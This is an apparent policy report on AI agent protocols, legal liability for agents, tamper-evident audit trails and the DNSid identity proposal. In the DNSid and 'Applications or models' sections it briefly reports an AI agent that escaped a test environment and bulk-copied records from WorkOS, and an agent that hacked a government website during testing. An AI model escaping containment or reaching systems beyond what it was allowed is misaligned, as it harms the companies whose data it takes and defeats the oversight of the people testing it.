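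So far, the companies have cooperated on agent protocols more than Drake expected. Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source software. The new foundation's backers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to *The Dawn of Universal AI Agents*, a promotional newsletter. The IETF has become involved too. Forkast reported that Huawei, China Mobile, Nokia and Deutsche Telekom were among those behind DAWN, a proposal for finding agents through the DNS. A separate session on 23 July 2026 was to consider creating a formal working group on how agents communicate.

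This does not refute Drake's reasoning about profit, because a shared way to reach tools saves every AI company work, which gives each a selfish reason to support MCP. A standard that let customers move their history and preferences to a competitor's assistant would be a much harder test of the companies' commitment.

Moving a protocol to a foundation also leaves the largest firms with considerable power. They can pay more engineers to work on it, and a new feature matters little until the most popular assistants support it. TechCrunch and CircleID observed that whoever sets the agent standards early could gain great influence. Cerf and Tatipamula share some of this concern. They describe AI as controlled by a handful of big technology companies, and they want neutral institutions because no single company or government controlled TCP/IP.

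But even a neutral protocol would not stop a few companies from controlling how people reach AI. An assistant could fully support A2A and still send its users only to businesses its owner preferred. Belli pointed out in Riyadh that many people in poorer countries use the internet mainly through WhatsApp, which now includes Meta's AI, so that may be the only AI they use. Sandrine Elmi Hersi, of the French telecoms regulator, worried that chatbots give people one answer where a search engine offered many pages.

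Cerf relies on competition to keep the companies in check. He told TechCrunch that no company can supply every agent people want, so "we're going to have to rely on the pressure coming from the users" (quoted by nocode.tech). This is plausible for businesses, because a manufacturer that buys agents from three suppliers will want the agents to work together and can switch suppliers if they don't.

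Individual users have less leverage. People have long been unable to send messages between popular messaging apps, and few switch apps, because their friends would have to switch too. The European Union eventually passed the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which requires the largest messaging services to let competitors connect to them on request. AI assistants could become just as hard to leave once they hold years of a user's preferences and correspondence.

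Open models, which anyone can download and run, would make it easier to build a competing assistant, but they would not force a dominant assistant to work with it. If user pressure fails, governments may have to require the largest assistants to accept agents from other companies, and such a rule would be much easier to write if a working protocol already existed.

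## Making someone answerable for what AI does

Once AI agents from different companies can do business with one another, some of their deals will go wrong, and whoever loses money will want to know who should pay. Cerf says a person or a company must always be liable. He would regulate AI according to the harm a particular use could do, and he wants agents to leave records that a court would accept.

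### Regulating uses by their risk

In Riyadh in 2024, Cerf suggested that any regulation of AI should look at applications and the risks they pose to users, "at least in the early days". According to the IGF transcript, he also asked providers to show that they have protected users from potential hazards. That amounts to a duty of due diligence, which requires a company to show it has taken care before anyone is hurt.

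The same language model can suggest a recipe or a dose of medicine. A regulator following Cerf's advice could leave the recipe service alone and ask the medical service's provider how often its recommendations had matched a doctor's.

Cerf spoke of risk to users, but the person at risk is often someone else. Luca Belli mentioned banks that use AI to decide on loans and police who use it to identify suspects. The applicant and the suspect did not choose the system, so a rule based on risk would have to protect everyone the system affects.

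Alejandro Pisanty, who favors extending existing rules to AI, added at the same workshop that officials should be liable for what they buy. He compared buying a biased system for allocating social security funds to buying cars without air bags. His approach makes the buyer answerable as well as the provider, and courts already know how to apply such rules. It works less well when there is no seller. Pisanty warned that people abandon open-source software that others still depend on, and someone who is harmed may then have nobody to sue.

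### Who should pay

According to InternetUA, Cerf said in October 2026 that nobody can shift the blame onto software and that the defendant must always be a person or a company. No punishment works on an AI system the way taking away a phone works on a child, but a company that has to pay damages has a reason to prevent the next mistake.

Courts have begun to reason in the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

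That case had one obvious defendant, but when an agent makes a bad purchase, the fault could lie with the developer of the model, the company that built the agent, the user who instructed it or the shop that gave it unclear information. Cerf's principle rules out holding the software responsible but does not determine which of these parties is. Yik Chan Chin told the Riyadh workshop that even national law had not settled who should take responsibility, or whether that responsibility should be civil or criminal.

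*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares AI agents to brokers and estate agents, who act for others with incomplete information and may unintentionally work against their clients' interests. Under long-established law, a client must generally honour a deal that the broker had authority to make, and a broker who goes beyond the client's instructions may owe the client compensation. An AI agent has no money, so the client would have to claim against the company that supplied it. That company's terms of service may exclude such claims, and courts or legislators will have to decide when those exclusions are enforceable.

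### Provenance and audit trails

A court also needs evidence. Cerf wants AI developers to keep better, verifiable records of where their training material came from (its provenance), so that people can judge its accuracy. He worries that language models lose details when they compress large amounts of text but still give persuasive answers. In Lillestrøm the next year, he asked for provenance for the information and references that models and agents use, so that people could evaluate the answers (IGF).

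The provenance of training data could expose carelessness, such as a company training a medical service on anonymous forum posts. It usually can't show which document led to a particular answer, because training blends the influence of an enormous number of documents in the same weights. References that a system looks up while answering are more useful to ordinary readers, who can open them and compare them with the answer.

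Cerf wants audit trails for AI agents, tamper-evident records of what an agent was told and did. Constellation Research reports that he wants cryptography to make them verifiable, so that they can serve as evidence. An investigator should be able to reconstruct what an agent decided, on whose authority, and which data or instructions influenced it.

A common way to make a record tamper-evident is to include in each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. The company that keeps the record could still alter an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints, so it should regularly give the latest one to an outsider.

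Cryptography cannot show that the company recorded everything, or that what it recorded was true, though it helps if both sides of a deal keep signed copies of their messages. An audit trail also cannot reliably show why a model acted. It can list the instructions the model received, but not which of them determined the decision. That matters little when an agent buys the wrong thing, since a court can decide who pays without knowing what happened inside the model. It matters much more when a bank's system refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, because the dispute is about why the loan was refused.

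A detailed trail also threatens the user's privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only a small part of this information, so the full trail should stay with the user or the agent's provider unless a dispute gives someone else a good reason to see it.

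### How DNSid works

An injured party must first know whose records to ask for. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, an AI security agent escaped from a researcher's test environment and, on 30 October 2026, copied records in bulk from a sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. WorkOS learned who owned the agent only when the researcher read the company's public notice and came forward.

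In July, Cerf had joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, then a division of the domain registry company Identity Digital, to work on this problem. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* lists the questions he raised: what authority an agent has, where it comes from, who is liable for the agent's behaviour and why anyone should trust it. The group's proposal, DNSid, deals mainly with finding who is liable.

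*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026), a draft for the IETF, sets out the design. Suppose a company called Helper runs a shopping agent. Helper gives the agent a domain name and publishes a short text record under it in the DNS. The record identifies Helper's own domain as the accountable one. It also gives the web addresses of two public keys and the agent's current status, and points to a log of the agent's history.

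Helper signs the record with its private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that Helper signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The agent signs its own messages with a different private key. Someone who steals the agent's key can impersonate the agent but cannot change who answers for it.

When Helper registers the agent, Helper and the agent each sign the same log entry with their own key, so a stranger can't pass off an agent as Helper's and Helper can't claim a stranger's agent. Nobody can change or delete the entry afterwards.

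A shop that receives an order from the agent can check its identity as follows:

1. It looks up the agent's record in the DNS, fetches Helper's public key and checks Helper's signature.
2. It opens a secure connection to the agent at the agent's domain name.
3. It retrieves the registration entry from the log, checks both signatures, and makes sure that the agent's present key is the original one or a documented successor.
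4. It checks that the agent's status is still active. If it gets no reply, it must treat the result as undetermined.

The agent replaces its key by using the old one to sign a log entry that introduces the new one. A thief with the old key could do the same. Helper would remedy this by permanently revoking the identity, and the agent would then need a new identity with an empty history.

Ihsanullah leaves changes of ownership for later work. If Helper sold the agent, the log would still show that Helper was responsible for earlier orders, but the agent could not take its identity and history to the new owner. Helper would face much the same problem if it replaced its signing key, which careful companies do routinely. This is a serious gap because the identity is meant to last. The draft also leaves the log's format to separate specifications, so for now a shop and an agent's owner would have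 to agree on one themselves.

DNSid addresses the problem of agents that create other agents. Responsibility always ends with the person or organisation that registered the accountable domain, never with another agent. The log can optionally record that one agent has given another limited authority, and when that authority expires.

### Tracing a wrong purchase

Suppose a user named Ana asks Helper's agent to buy one printer for up to €300, and it orders ten for €3,000. Ana refuses to pay, and by the time the shop complains, Helper has retired the agent.

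The shop has kept the agent's signed order. It checks the signature against the key that the log lists for the agent on that day, and confirms that Helper was the accountable owner. If the log is public, the shop can do this without asking Helper. If Helper's domain registration hides its name, the shop may need the registrar's cooperation or a court order to find out who Helper is.

The shop now knows whom to contact, but not who should pay. Under DNSid, a company that runs agents for its users is the accountable party, and it relies on its own records to link an order to a particular user. Helper's audit trail therefore has to show what Ana typed and what the agent sent. If Ana typed "ten", the bill is probably hers. If she typed "one" and the shop's page was clear, Helper looks responsible. The shop also needs a record of what its page displayed, because it may have caused the mistake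 itself if it listed a box of ten as a single item.

The parties may also disagree about whether the agent was allowed to spend €3,000. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether the request should be allowed. Even if everyone accepts the facts, there is still the legal question of whether a shop may rely on an order that went beyond the user's instructions.

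### Should agents have to register?

DNSid would have led WorkOS to the intruding agent's owner only if the agent had presented an identity. An agent that has escaped from a test may not present one, and a criminal has good reason to keep an agent from doing so. Participation in DNSid is voluntary. Shops could encourage it by refusing orders from unidentified agents, but that would not stop intruders, since they don't place orders.

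A government could require owners to register agents that spend money or sign contracts, as it does with cars. This would give honest companies a common duty and make it possible to punish owners who ignored it, once they were found. But knowing who owns an agent does not show that the agent is safe. A fraudster can buy a domain name and publish a valid DNSid record. Ihsanullah explicitly leaves it to others to decide whether an owner is trustworthy.

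A lasting identity also puts honest users' privacy at risk. If someone's personal agent used the same name at a pharmacy, a bank and a job site, the three could combine their records about that person. Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that make this possible. An agent that served thousands of people under one name would reveal less about each of them, but businesses would then depend more on the provider's records in a dispute.

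### Rival proposals and the domain industry

DNSid has several competitors that also use the DNS. The Agent Name Service began at GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, and became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026 with eleven named backers, including Cisco and Cloudflare. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a registration authority checks that an agent's owner controls a domain and then issues two certificates. The service also helps agents find one another. It was still immature in June, when the Cloud Security Alliance found that the sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration.

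Verisign's proposal is mainly about finding agents. It would add two types of DNS record, one describing how to connect to an agent and what it can do, the other listing where to look for such descriptions. Groundmark, a project of Elliot Noss, the former head of the domain company Tucows, addresses Cerf's concern more directly. An agent signs its requests, and an identity service confirms who operates the agent. The service must disclose how it checked. That would help the printer shop learn whether Helper was a real business, provided the service checked properly.

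The IETF has not chosen among these. Anyone may submit a draft, and the one for DNSid is an individual submission that expires on 31 December 2026 unless its author renews it. In July, the IETF held an exploratory session in Vienna on how to find agents. By September, Domain Brief reported that the session had not led to a working group, though participants were discussing a draft charter. At the November meeting in San Francisco, a session called AUDIT discussed how to trace agents' interactions and the authority people delegate to them, which is closer to the audit trails Cerf wants than anything in DNSid.

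The domain industry would profit if agents needed domain names. Identity Digital says it operates more than 34 million domains, and Domain Name Wire's *Birth certificates for AI agents* (2026) noted that agent identity could help the business grow. Ihsanullah, who led the technical work at Innovation Labs, writes that accountability and privacy are strongest when each agent has its own registered domain. A company with a thousand agents would then pay a thousand registration fees. The draft also permits a company to put all its agents under a domain it already owns, at no extra cost.

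Identity Digital spun the project out in September as a company called Known. In supporting DNSid, Cerf is therefore supporting a commercial venture he advises. Using the DNS does have advantages, because it already works everywhere and registries have established procedures for disputes over names. Other engineers have proposed ways to identify agents without the DNS.

### Applications or models

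Regulating applications works best when a company has already put a product on sale. The agent that broke into WorkOS had escaped from a researcher's test environment, and the OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website was being tested at the time. Neither victim used the agent, so a rule about an application's risk to its users would not have covered either case.

Sandra Mahannan, a data scientist at an AI and robotics company, argued in Riyadh that regulation should fall most heavily on developers and on the models themselves. She was mainly concerned about data quality and biased answers, problems that one model can pass on to every application built on it. Cerf did not reply before the session ended. His phrase "at least in the early days" leaves room for rules on models later, but he did not say what would justify them.

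The European Union's AI Act sorts applications by risk, much as Cerf suggested, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be used in many applications. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce any large-scale risks to society, and report serious incidents. A regulator can therefore act on a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, before knowing which product will include it.

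Liability covers more cases than rules on applications do, because a victim can sue whoever released or lost control of an agent even if no product was involved. But it applies only after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an AI system disabled a country's hospitals, the developer might go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large losses. Testing before release is a better safeguard against the largest ones, but Cerf's proposals do not provide for it unless a provider's duty of care extends to the model it uses.

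Even the EU's AI Act may leave a gap. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers could argue that the exemption covers an agent that escapes during a test. The developer would still have to answer in court for the harm, as Cerf wants, if the victim could find out whose agent it was.
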